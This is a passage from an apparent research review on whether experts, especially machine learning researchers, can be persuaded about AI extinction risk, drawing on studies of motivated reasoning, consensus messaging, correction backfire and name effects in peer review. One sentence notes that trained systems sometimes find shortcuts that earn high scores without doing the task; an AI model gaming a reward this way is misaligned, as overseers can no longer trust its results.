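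This reasoning doesn't have to be conscious. The academic reads a warning, looks harder for flaws than they would in a reassuring article, finds some, and sincerely concludes that the warning is poor. If everyone in the department does this, the whole group can end up badly wrong about something important, even though the mistake does almost no harm to any one of them.

The theory is about sincere belief. An anonymous survey would reveal the concerns of a researcher who worries in private but keeps quiet at work. Anonymity would make much less difference to the answers of a researcher whose group loyalty had already shaped what they found convincing.

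In this account, intelligence doesn't protect people from motivated reasoning. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) found that the members of the public who were best at stopping to reflect were also the most likely to reason in line with their political side. A better reasoner can find better objections to an unwelcome conclusion. Under the deficit model, by contrast, disagreement should shrink as people become more skilled.

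Two steps in this theory are weaker for machine learning researchers than for voters. The first is that one person's mistaken belief does little harm. Someone who decides how a company trains its largest systems could do real harm by being wrong, so this step is weakest for some of the people campaigners most want to reach. The second is weaker because researchers make their careers by correcting each other. That helps less with AI risk than with ordinary technical claims, because researchers can't test claims about human extinction by experiment as they can claims about how to train a network.

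It is also unclear which group a machine learning researcher is loyal to, though it could be their employer. Companies that sell AI have an interest in dismissing its dangers, but several of their leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so loyalty to some firms might make researchers more worried. If working in industry shaped opinion, industry researchers and academics should give different answers, but their median answers matched in the 2023 Expert Survey. This is only weak evidence against an effect of employers, since "industry" combines companies with very different cultures.

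The group could also be the field as a whole. A researcher may hear talk of extinction as an outside attack on machine learning, and defend the field. Or the group could be a camp within the AI debate, with its own friends, funders and social media accounts. Field's survey suggests that most researchers don't belong to such a camp. Where camps exist, loyalty should affect both sides. A safety researcher whose friends all expect catastrophe would risk their disapproval by becoming less worried.

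There are so many candidate groups that almost any pattern of opinion could seem to confirm the theory afterwards. Testing the theory requires naming the group in advance and finding out what its members believe.

### Distrust without bias

A rival explanation is that people who hardly change their views after seeing a warning may be updating correctly, given how little they trust the source.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI risk is real. A reliable source would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it is not. An unreliable source would issue one with probability 0.6 either way, perhaps because warnings attract attention or donations. The researcher doesn't know whether the source is reliable, and assigns probability *t* that it is.

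If the risk is real, the chance of a warning is 0.6 from either kind of source. If the risk is not real, the chance is 0.2*t* + 0.6(1 − *t*). By Bayes' rule, the probability of the risk after the warning is:

(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × [0.2*t* + 0.6(1 − *t*)])

| Trust in the source (*t*) | Chance of a warning if the risk is not real | Belief after one warning | Limit after an unbroken run of warnings |
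|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 13.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.56 | 5.3% | 5.5% |

In this example, three unbiased researchers start with the same belief, hear the same words and reason in the same way. One nearly triples their estimate while another barely changes it, only because they trust the source to different degrees.

The last column assumes that each warning is a fresh judgement by the same source. At 50% trust, no number of warnings from that source can raise the researcher's estimate above 9.5%, because a long run of them fits an unreliable source as well as it fits a real risk. Three warnings from separate sources, each trusted at 50%, would raise the estimate to about 15%, but only if the sources' reliability is independent. If three signatories of an open letter share a funder and a circle of friends, a sceptic can reasonably treat them as closer to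 one source than three.

The warning should also change how much the researcher trusts the source. Someone who began by giving the source a 50% chance of being reliable should now lower that to about 27%, because a reliable source would probably not have warned of something so unlikely. A researcher can therefore disbelieve the warning and trust its source less without being prejudiced.

Distrust can even make a warning backfire. Suppose a researcher suspects that an unreliable company hides real dangers and boasts about imaginary ones, so that it warns with probability 0.3 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it is not. If the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the company is reliable, its warning should lower their estimate of the probability that the risk is real from 5% to 3%. The same warning should raise the estimate of a colleague who is 90% sure the company is reliable from 60%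 to 78%, leaving both surer of what they already thought.

Psychologists call this belief polarization, and many have taken it as proof of irrationality. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it need not be. The paper uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how hypotheses and evidence bear on one another. With these, it works out when two careful reasoners with opposing beliefs should both become more confident after seeing the same data, and when both should become less confident. In their earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, polarization was relatively common among the models they simulated.

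This shows that people who polarize could be reasoning well, but it doesn't show that they are. *Rational Irrationality*, a paper on climate opinion, uses the same kind of network to reproduce opposite reactions to the same evidence. But a network with enough adjustable assumptions can often match the behaviour of biased people too.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst raises a more basic objection in *Rational Polarization*. In the standard Bayesian picture, people can't predict which way new evidence will move them on average. The researcher who fully trusts the source has a 22% chance of hearing a warning, which would raise their estimate to 13.6%, and a 78% chance of hearing nothing, which would lower it to 2.6%. The weighted average is 5%, where they started. Yet people often can predict where their opinions will go. A doctoral student choosing between two laboratories may be fairly sure that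 five years in one would leave them worried about AI and five years in the other would not. Differences in trust alone can't explain such predictable change. Dorst thinks it can still be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions.

### Telling loyalty from distrust

Group loyalty and distrust are hard to separate because loyalty can cause distrust. A researcher may set *t*, their trust in the source, low for a good reason, such as its record of failed predictions, or because the source belongs to a rival camp. Trusting a source less after hearing its conclusion isn't proof of bias either, since the researcher in the example was right to do so. A careful test would measure people's trust in the source before they hear the message, then check whether it falls afterwards by more than the arithmetic justifies.

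Evidence that researchers can check for themselves gives a cleaner test of whether distrust or group loyalty is the obstacle. If it is distrust, a result they can reproduce on their own computers should sway even those who think little of the people who first reported it. If it is group loyalty, they should find reasons to discount that result too. The two obstacles also need different remedies. Kahan's is to keep factual questions from becoming signs of group membership, which would do little for someone who doubts a source because of its record.

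When a message from a respected colleague persuades someone, several of the theories could explain why, because a colleague is likely to be expert, trusted and a member of the same group. Studies that vary only the message or only the speaker can rule out some explanations but rarely leave just one.

| Theory | What should move an expert | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit model | An argument or result they did not know | Experts learn and understand it, but their views stay the same |
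| Source credibility | The same message from someone more expert or less self-interested | The speaker's name makes no difference |
| Two routes | Good arguments if the issue matters to them now, and reputations if it seems remote | Involved experts respond more to names than to arguments |
| Identity-protective cognition | Support from within their own group | Experts' views do not follow their group's, or the ablest members of rival groups agree most |
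| Rational distrust | A trusted source, several independent ones, or evidence they can check | Experts reject results they have checked, or trust measured beforehand does not predict who moves |

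## Experiments on the public: information, consensus and correction

Psychologists and political scientists have tested these theories many times on the public, mostly with messages about climate change, vaccines, gun control and conspiracy theories. People who know more science do not agree more about disputed risks. But when researchers give people a specific, relevant fact, most groups shift their views slightly towards it.

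### Knowledge and political division

If the deficit model explained doubts about climate change, Americans who knew more science should worry about it more, and political opponents should agree more as their knowledge grew. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested both predictions in a survey of 1,540 US adults. Respondents rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved 14 word problems that measured their numeracy, or skill with numbers.

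Both predictions failed. Concern fell very slightly as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. Values mattered far more. "Hierarchical individualists", who favour clear social ranks and little interference with business, rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while "egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and shared responsibility, rated it at 7.4. As scores rose, concern rose slightly among the egalitarians (0.08) and fell slightly among the hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the two groups were furthest apart among the highest scorers. Opinions on nuclear power followed the same pattern.

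The widening was small, since a correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The survey also can't show that learning science makes anyone more partisan, because people who follow politics closely may both know more science and have firmer loyalties. And it measured textbook knowledge, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, which Besley and Yeo distinguish from information about the risk itself. The result is good evidence that better science teaching would not settle the climate dispute, but little evidence about whether a particular argument would change minds.

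### The gun-control experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested for biased reasoning by showing Americans a made-up study of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75. It rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21.

Crime fell in 25% of the cities with a ban and in only 16% of those without one, so the data favour the ban. A quick reading suggests the opposite, because 223, the number of cities with a ban where crime rose, is much bigger than the other numbers. Other participants saw the same numbers with the labels switched, so the data counted against the ban. Two more groups were told the numbers came from a trial of a skin cream for rashes. Everyone had to say what the study showed.

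In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, numerate participants answered correctly more often than the rest when the subject was skin cream, but on gun control they did better only if the correct answer suited their politics. The researchers called this "motivated numeracy" and took it as evidence that able people use their abilities to protect the beliefs of their group.

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, argue that Kahan's proposed mechanism involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. On their account, a numerate liberal who glances at the table and thinks it counts against the ban dislikes that answer, does the arithmetic and finds that the table favours the ban. A numerate conservative likes the same first impression and stops there. Neither has distorted the evidence, but only the liberal has checked it.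 In the same way, a machine learning researcher sceptical of AI risk could easily find an error in a paper on the subject that a worried colleague did not look for.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find the numeracy effect. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, repeated the study with about 3,000 people, and did not reproduce the effect. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, participants did read the data in a biased way, but the more numerate ones were not the most biased. In one experiment in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two fictitious studies.

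Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, may have found the reason for the inconsistency. They gave the task to 1,000 Americans and found no motivated numeracy when they grouped people by politics. They did find it when they grouped people by their prior beliefs about gun control, which were only weakly related to their politics (a correlation of 0.24). They also found it for the skin cream. Hardly anyone has a group identity to protect in judging an imaginary cream, so these participants were probably defending a hunch. Yu and Opfer suggest that the effect may simply be overconfidence among people who are good with numbers. Only about half the answers were correct, no better than guessing, so the finer patterns in their data need to be replicated.

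Participants only had to say what the table showed. An earlier opinion can be a good reason to doubt a new study, as in the example of the researcher who distrusts a source, but not to misread its results. The evidence for biased reading is therefore fairly good, though the evidence that cleverness makes the bias worse is weak.

### Opposing groups tend to move together

*Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), by the political scientist Alexander Coppock, brings together randomised experiments that measured how far information changes opinions. Americans in these experiments read evidence or arguments on political subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Democrats and Republicans, and people with different levels of education, tended to shift their opinions towards the message by similar small amounts.

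Two groups can both be persuaded in this way and still disagree. Suppose one group supports a policy at 30 points out of 100 and another at 70. If an article moves both up by 4 points, they are still 40 points apart. A survey taken at one time, like Kahan's, would show only the gap, and a reader could wrongly conclude that neither side listens to evidence.

There are exceptions, such as the negative-emotion material that put off doubters in the climate experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues. Coppock's result also concerns group averages, and individuals within a group may react quite differently. But the result does count against the assumption that a message which persuades one camp will usually repel the other.

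### Consensus messages

A consensus message tells people what share of experts accept a claim. The most studied example is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single reading of a consensus message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and their own belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. This means that about 65% of the time, a random person who had read the message would give a higher estimate of the consensus than a random person who had not. The reader would have the stronger personal belief about 53% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if the message had no effect.

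Most of those experiments were done in rich Western countries. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the message works elsewhere, with 10,527 participants on six continents. Participants first guessed what percentage of climate scientists agreed, and their average answer was about 85%. Some then read the 97% message, while a control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. Before answering again, everyone read a paragraph about a science fiction film, which made it harder to guess what the survey was about.

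| Outcome (effect in standard deviations) | van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 43 experiments | Većkalov and colleagues, 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the scientific claim | 0.12 | 0.06 (climate change is happening), 0.10 (humans cause it) |
| Worry | not included | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | not included | 0.02 |

The effects were smaller for outcomes less directly related to the message. The largest effect is the least impressive, because participants had just read the number they were asked to estimate, and some may have simply repeated it. The smallest effect was on support for public action, and the evidence slightly favoured there being no effect at all. Većkalov and colleagues conclude that a single message does not seem to be enough to change people's policy preferences.

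Some participants also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This had no added effect on their belief in a crisis, their worry or their support for action. One reason may be that people already estimated the figure at about 84%. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to convince people, because even a little perceived dissent among experts can weaken a consensus message.

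People on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of the consensus more than others did, because they began further from the true figure. A left-leaning person would probably have moved more than a right-leaning person who started with the same estimate. There is some sign that politics affects how people respond to the message, but no sign that it reverses the effect.

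Većkalov and colleagues measured opinions within minutes. They cite other studies that still detected the effect on estimates of the consensus days or weeks later.

### The Czech vaccine trial

The best evidence that a consensus message can change behaviour comes from a vaccine trial in the Czech Republic. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) describes a February 2021 survey of 9,650 doctors, conducted with the help of the national medical chamber. Of these doctors, 89% trusted the approved Covid vaccines and 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be. In a separate sample of 2,101 adults, about nine in ten people underestimated both figures, and the most common guess was 50%.

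In March 2021, Bartoš and colleagues showed a random half of those adults three charts of the doctors' answers and showed the other half nothing about the doctors. Two weeks later, the people who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust in the vaccines about 5 points higher than the control group did. The vaccine became available to all adults that summer, and from July the people who had seen the charts were about 4 points more likely to have had it. The gap was still there at the end of November, almost nine months after they saw the charts. Since 70 to 75% of the control group were vaccinated during those months, the charts cut the number of unvaccinated people by about 13 to 16%.

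People may say they were vaccinated because they think researchers want to hear it. To check for this, Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask the same people, and only two gave contradictory answers. They also compared answers with official vaccination certificates. This kind of bias, called a demand effect, would normally appear straight after the message and then fade, but the difference in reported vaccination grew over months as people became eligible.

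The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The estimate ranges from 3.5 to 4.4 points depending on which differences between the groups the analysis adjusts for. By a rough calculation from the published significance test, the lower estimate is compatible with a true effect from under 1 point to nearly 7. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a later set of studies from December 2021, found that people who thought experts agreed about vaccines were more supportive of vaccination, but telling people about the consensus did not increase support. Many people had made up their minds by then, which may explain why the results differ.

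The charts mostly affected people who had underestimated doctors' trust in the vaccine and people who had not planned to get it, though Bartoš and colleagues call this analysis tentative. The charts gave people new information about a group whose advice they already respected, on a decision each person could make alone. Views on climate policy are harder to change this way, because knowing scientists agree about the cause doesn't tell people which policy to support.

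### The search for backfire

The idea that corrections backfire became well known largely through *When Corrections Fail* (2010) by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In a 2005 experiment, conservatives who read a correction of a false belief about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq held the belief more strongly. But in a second experiment in 2006, described in *Processing political misinformation*, conservatives moved towards the truth. Nyhan and Reifler thought that the war might have become less important to them by then.

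Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 politically charged issues with more than 10,100 people and found no backfire on any issue. Neither experiment in *Processing political misinformation* showed the effect, and belief in false claims stayed lower after an explanation than before.

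Corrections might also backfire because they repeat the myth, which makes it more familiar, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* found such an effect in one experiment, but its later experiments gave mostly contrary evidence. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* tried to replicate an earlier study in which vaccine corrections had backfired. It tested people immediately and a week later, and found no backfire from familiarity or fear.

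A 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, summarised in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, gives two likely reasons why the early studies found so much backfire. Many of the studies measured belief with a single question, and answers to a single question vary a good deal by chance. In a small subgroup, such as strong conservatives, a chance rise in belief can look like backfire. Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly.

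Some studies still report backfire. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* lists published cases, including one in which Republicans supported climate policy less after reading about the effects of climate change on health, and one in which a consensus message backfired among strong supporters of free markets. But chance alone would produce a few such cases among many experiments. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no overall evidence that consensus messages backfire, although they may cause reactance, the irritation people feel when they seem to be being pushed.

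Campaigners can be fairly confident that a factual message will not usually make a large group of people believe the opposite, but they can't rule out that it pushes some people that way. An average rise of 2 points could come from everyone moving up by 2, or from most people moving up by 4 and a few moving down by 14. This type of experiment can't show how far the message moved any one person, because each person either reads it or doesn't.

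Most of the experiments also took place in private. Changing an answer in an online survey doesn't bring the embarrassment a researcher may feel when conceding a point in front of colleagues. The experiments also usually measured belief in one factual claim. A message can leave that belief unchanged or make it more accurate, and still make people trust the speaker less or skip the next talk. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, short videos that taught people to spot manipulation also made viewers slightly worse at recognising harmless content as harmless, and slightly more willing to share some of the manipulative content.

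### Answering people's own objections

Most of these messages were the same for everyone, so readers who doubted a claim for a reason the message didn't address got no answer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested tailored replies in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in their own words and gave the evidence they found convincing. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

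Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the fall was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers stopped leaning towards their theory. These are large effects for the field. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of earlier attempts, found that about half of them only prompted people to think in a certain way before they encountered a conspiracy theory. Where those prompts worked, the effects were mostly small.

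The chatbot both tailored its answers to each person and supplied a lot of relevant evidence. The control group got neither, so the experiment can't show whether the tailoring mattered. A good article on the same theory might have done nearly as well. Some older evidence suggests that reasons matter more than sympathy. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested three approaches on 813 Hungarians. Rational counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and so did ridiculing the believers, but encouraging empathy with the people accused in the theories did not. The ridicule result suggests that a method can change people's answers without giving them a good reason to change them.

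Two follow-ups make it unlikely that people trusted the chatbot because they think of machines as impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a person. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, report that chatbots reduced belief in health conspiracy theories despite people seeing them as AI.

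In these experiments, believers first told the chatbot which piece of evidence they relied on, so it could answer that one. This may be the experiments' most useful feature for someone who wants to change a researcher's mind about AI risk. A prepared talk can't respond to each listener this way, and an audience of researchers will have many different reasons for doubt.

### From the public to specialists

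The experiments on climate change, vaccines and conspiracy theories concern questions on which experts largely agree. Participants knew less than the source of the message and could reasonably defer to it. Machine learning researchers are themselves among the experts on AI risk, and their field is divided about it.

That division makes it hard to write a consensus message about AI risk. A campaigner could truthfully say that roughly half of the researchers in the 2023 Expert Survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, but such an even split gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind. If 88% agreement was too low to add anything in the climate experiment, 50% may be even less persuasive.

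Such a message could still work by correcting researchers' beliefs about what their colleagues think. The Czech charts changed behaviour because most people had badly underestimated doctors' trust. Researchers who think almost none of their colleagues worry about extinction might likewise speak more openly if they saw the survey's figures. But existing surveys don't show whether researchers underestimate their colleagues' concern, and the figures might make any who overestimate it less worried.

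Specialists have also heard more of the arguments. The consensus message had the largest effect on people who were least familiar with it, so a researcher who has read several essays on AI risk should be harder to move with another. Researchers can also raise objections that nobody can settle by looking up a fact. A chatbot can show someone who thinks the Moon landing was faked that a suspicious photograph has an ordinary explanation. But if a researcher objects that nothing in present training methods would produce a machine with dangerous goals of its own, the reply has to rely on incomplete experiments and on judgement about systems that don't yet exist. The researcher may also be right, in which case a good dialogue would change the campaigner's mind.

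Experts can change their beliefs in response to evidence. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, studied 1,096 psychologists and found that they changed their beliefs about effects in their field considerably after new experiments tested those effects, but by less than the evidence warranted.

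## Experiments on experts: how professionals weigh evidence and reputation

Researchers have also run experiments on professionals such as judges, scientists, and peer reviewers. These people know their subject about as well as anyone trying to persuade them, so they resemble machine learning researchers more closely than the public does. Most responded to evidence about their own work, but they also responded to famous names, probably more than they would have admitted.

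### Judges and politically loaded cases

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition implies that able people are at least as likely as others to bend evidence towards their group's view. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested whether this holds for professionals doing the work they trained for. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, they gave two legal problems to 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone had to rule as a judge would.

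In one case, the defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve on the Mexican border, where the law banned leaving "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people who crossed the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who would drink the water themselves while building a border fence. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning centre without knowing that the law forbade it. The centre gave out information on abortion services in one version and counselled women on alternatives to abortion in the other. The details that varied had no bearing on what the law meant, so they should not have affected anyone's ruling.

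Values did affect the public's rulings. Among hierarchical individualists, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% ruled against the construction workers. Egalitarian communitarians leaned the other way, with 52% ruling against the aid workers and 74% against the construction workers. The table combines the two cases. "Sway" is how much more likely people were, on average, to find that the defendant broke the law when that ruling suited their values.

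| Group | Participants | Average sway | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 800 | 22 points | 16 to 28 |
| Law students | 284 | 12 points | −2 to 26 |
| Lawyers | 217 | 2 points | −12 to 16 |
| Judges | 253 | −5 points | −17 to 7 |

The professionals were clearly less biased than the public, but the intervals are too wide to show that they had no bias. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' rulings fit a sway of zero about twenty times better than a sway of 10 points, whereas the lawyers' rulings fit zero only about twice as well. Lawyers also had little room to differ on the police case, since at least 82% of each opposing camp found a violation in both versions. And the cases were imaginary, whereas a real judge has to face the press, colleagues and the parties to the case.

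The participants also rated the danger from things like global warming and legal marijuana. On these questions judges and lawyers split according to their values, much as the public did, even though the judges had agreed about the water containers.

Kahan and colleagues explain this with Howard Margolis's theory of professional judgement, in which much of an expert's skill is recognising patterns quickly. Strong chess players beat weaker ones more by seeing that a position resembles others that have worked out well than by calculating further ahead. Experts learn these patterns over years of reviewing their successes and failures. A lawyer reading about the water containers therefore concentrates on what "debris" means in that kind of law, and hardly notices the politics of the defendants. The same lawyer has not learned such patterns for global warming, so group loyalty influences them as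 much as it does anyone else.

General reasoning ability probably didn't protect the judges. In an earlier study, state judges scored nearly twice as high as the public on a test of careful reflection, which should make them more partisan under Kahan's theory. Legal training is a better explanation, because the law students had some of it and, on the best estimate, were swayed about half as much as the public.

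Kahan and colleagues think scientists probably have similar protection when they judge risks in their own field. They say this should weaken the suspicion that climate scientists are biased without ruling it out, and that the best test would be to study the scientists themselves.

### Whether AI risk lies inside machine learning expertise

Whether machine learning researchers have this protection when judging AI risk depends on the claim. The capability claim is closest to their daily work. New systems come out every few months, and researchers soon learn whether they guessed the systems' abilities correctly. Even so, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated near-term progress.

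The goals claim is further from what researchers know. Many have seen a trained system find a shortcut that earned a high score without doing the task, so they have some patterns to draw on. But they have no experience of systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, and they disagree about whether the shortcuts show what such systems would do.

The claim that AI could cause a catastrophe depends partly on how companies, governments and armies would behave, which training in machine learning doesn't cover. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction the way weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day. If Margolis is right about how people acquire expertise, a machine learning researcher estimating the chance of catastrophe is in roughly the same position as a judge rating the danger of global warming. So is a safety researcher who has spent ten years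 on the question, because argument doesn't provide the corrections that train a chess player.

The 2023 Expert Survey fits this reading but doesn't prove it. Most of the lawyers and judges agreed on how to rule, while the machine learning researchers gave very different probabilities of extinction that depended on the question's wording. But under the theory, experts can disagree as long as their disagreements don't follow group loyalties. A better test would be to show researchers the same experiment with a result that makes AI look either dangerous or safe, and ask them to rate the method.

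### How scientists react to new results

Koehler (1993), *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, asked scientists to rate research reports that either agreed or disagreed with their existing beliefs. One study tested advanced graduate students in the sciences, and the other tested practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with them, and in the student study the effect was larger among those with strong beliefs. The effect was also larger for general impressions, such as the quality of the method, than for specific points, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

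Koehler acknowledged that this may not be bias, since an earlier opinion can be a good reason to doubt a new study. The ratings show that scientists marked down results that contradicted their opinions, but not whether they marked them down too much.

McDiarmid's study of psychologists compared how far beliefs moved with how far they should have moved. Participants read summaries of findings that groups of laboratories were about to test again in replication studies. For each finding, participants estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. They estimated both again once the replication results were known.

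Suppose a psychologist estimates an effect at 0.6 on some scale, with a standard error of 0.2, and a large replication then finds 0.1, with a standard error of 0.05. Bayes' rule weights each estimate by one over the square of its standard error, so the replication counts sixteen times as much as the earlier belief. The new estimate should be (0.6 + 16 × 0.1) ÷ 17, or about 0.13. Lowering the estimate to 0.3 would be a large change, but it would still give the earlier belief too much weight.

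The real psychologists also updated their beliefs too little, whether the evidence should have raised or lowered their confidence. *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), which reports this research, found little sign of motivated reasoning. Participants did not become more critical of a replication when criticising it would have protected their earlier belief. The paper found no evidence that a personal stake in a finding, or a lack of expertise in it, kept people from updating. According to UC Merced (2021), one researcher's university, it also made no difference whether the results matched participants' expectations.

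The participants predicted fairly accurately how much their views would change. If machine learning researchers can do the same, someone who wants to persuade them could ask beforehand which results would change their minds, and by how much.

The study's main weakness is that its standard for how much people should change their beliefs assumes they trust the replications. A psychologist who thinks the replicating laboratories were careless, or that the effect appears only in some settings, is right to change their beliefs less. The psychologists had also agreed to take part in research on their own beliefs, so they may have been more open-minded than most of their colleagues.

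The reports in Koehler's studies may have been easier to dismiss than these replications, because a sceptic can doubt a single report more easily than the same result from many laboratories. If machine learning researchers are like the psychologists, a finding about AI systems that several independent groups have reproduced should persuade them more than a striking demonstration from one company.

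### Names on statements

In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) tested whether economists judge a statement by its content or by its author. They showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries statements by prominent economists and secretly varied the name attached to each one. Participants saw a mainstream economist's name, the name of a less mainstream economist with a different outlook, or no name.

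In one experiment, economists agreed significantly less with a statement when it had a less mainstream name on it, and they also agreed less when it had no name. Yet 82% of them had said that people should pay attention only to a statement's content, according to the summary in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

Reputation can be a reasonable guide to whether a claim is true, so Javdani and Chang looked for signs that the economists were using it as evidence. Someone who does so should be less sure of their judgement without a name, and should need the name less in their own specialty. But Javdani and Chang found that changing or removing the name did not affect the economists' confidence in their answers, and that it influenced the answers of specialists in the relevant area about as much as everyone else's. The effect also differed substantially with the economists'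 politics.

They conclude that ideology or deference to authority biased the answers, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that names affected them. A sentence about free markets can mean different things coming from a defender of markets and from a critic, so some participants may have been judging different claims. Economists with different politics may also honestly disagree about whose work has held up.

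### Names on papers

Reviewers have a whole paper to judge, so they should need the author's name less. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, and in double-blind review they don't. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two systems at a computer science conference on web search and data mining, where many papers use machine learning. Each of 500 papers went to four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and institutions and two who could not. Nearly all of the reviewers replied.

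Seeing the authors' names and institutions raised the odds that a reviewer would favour a paper by a factor of 1.63 for famous authors, 1.58 for top universities and 2.10 for top companies (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook). A paper with a 30% chance of a favourable review from someone who couldn't see the names would have about a 41%, 40% or 47% chance, respectively, from someone who could. The estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the company factor runs from about 1.3 to 3.4.

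The method may also have found bias where there was none. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that Tomkins and colleagues measured each paper's quality by the scores of the reviewers who couldn't see the names. Those reviewers' scores had a correlation of only about 0.38 with each other, so they were a poor measure of quality. If famous authors write better papers on average, fair reviewers who can see the names will still favour those papers more than the scores predict, because they notice quality that the scores missed, and the test would count this as bias. In simulations without any bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found that the test could report bias at least half the time, instead of the intended 5%. They do not claim that the conference's reviewers were unbiased.

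The reviewers also chose which papers to bid for, and those who could see the names bid more often for papers from top universities and companies. They may have preferred those papers for reasons other than the names. But the papers themselves had the names removed for every reviewer, and those who could see the names saw them only on the conference website, which would tend to make the effect of seeing them look smaller.

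In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by sending out one paper under different names. The paper, on finance, was by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review it and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, since a name could have influenced who agreed to review.

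| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper higher on every quality question, including whether the data supported the conclusions. The paper was otherwise identical, so the name must have changed how they read it or how generously they scored it.

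This is the largest effect of a name on experts in any of these studies, but it comes from one paper, one journal and one very famous author. The reviewers also knew their reports would be part of a study. The penalty for being unknown was less robust than the benefit of being famous. When the invitation carried Inoua's name, the reviewers who accepted were less harsh, and the difference from fully anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

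Other studies also suggest that prestige helps in some settings but not others. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment in which 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal judged a fabricated study that either named two past presidents of the surgeons' professional academy as its authors or named no one. Reviewers who saw the names were significantly more favourable. But in an older experiment, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review, and authors from the most prestigious universities did about equally well under both. *The present and future of peer review* concludes that biases in reviewing depend heavily on context.

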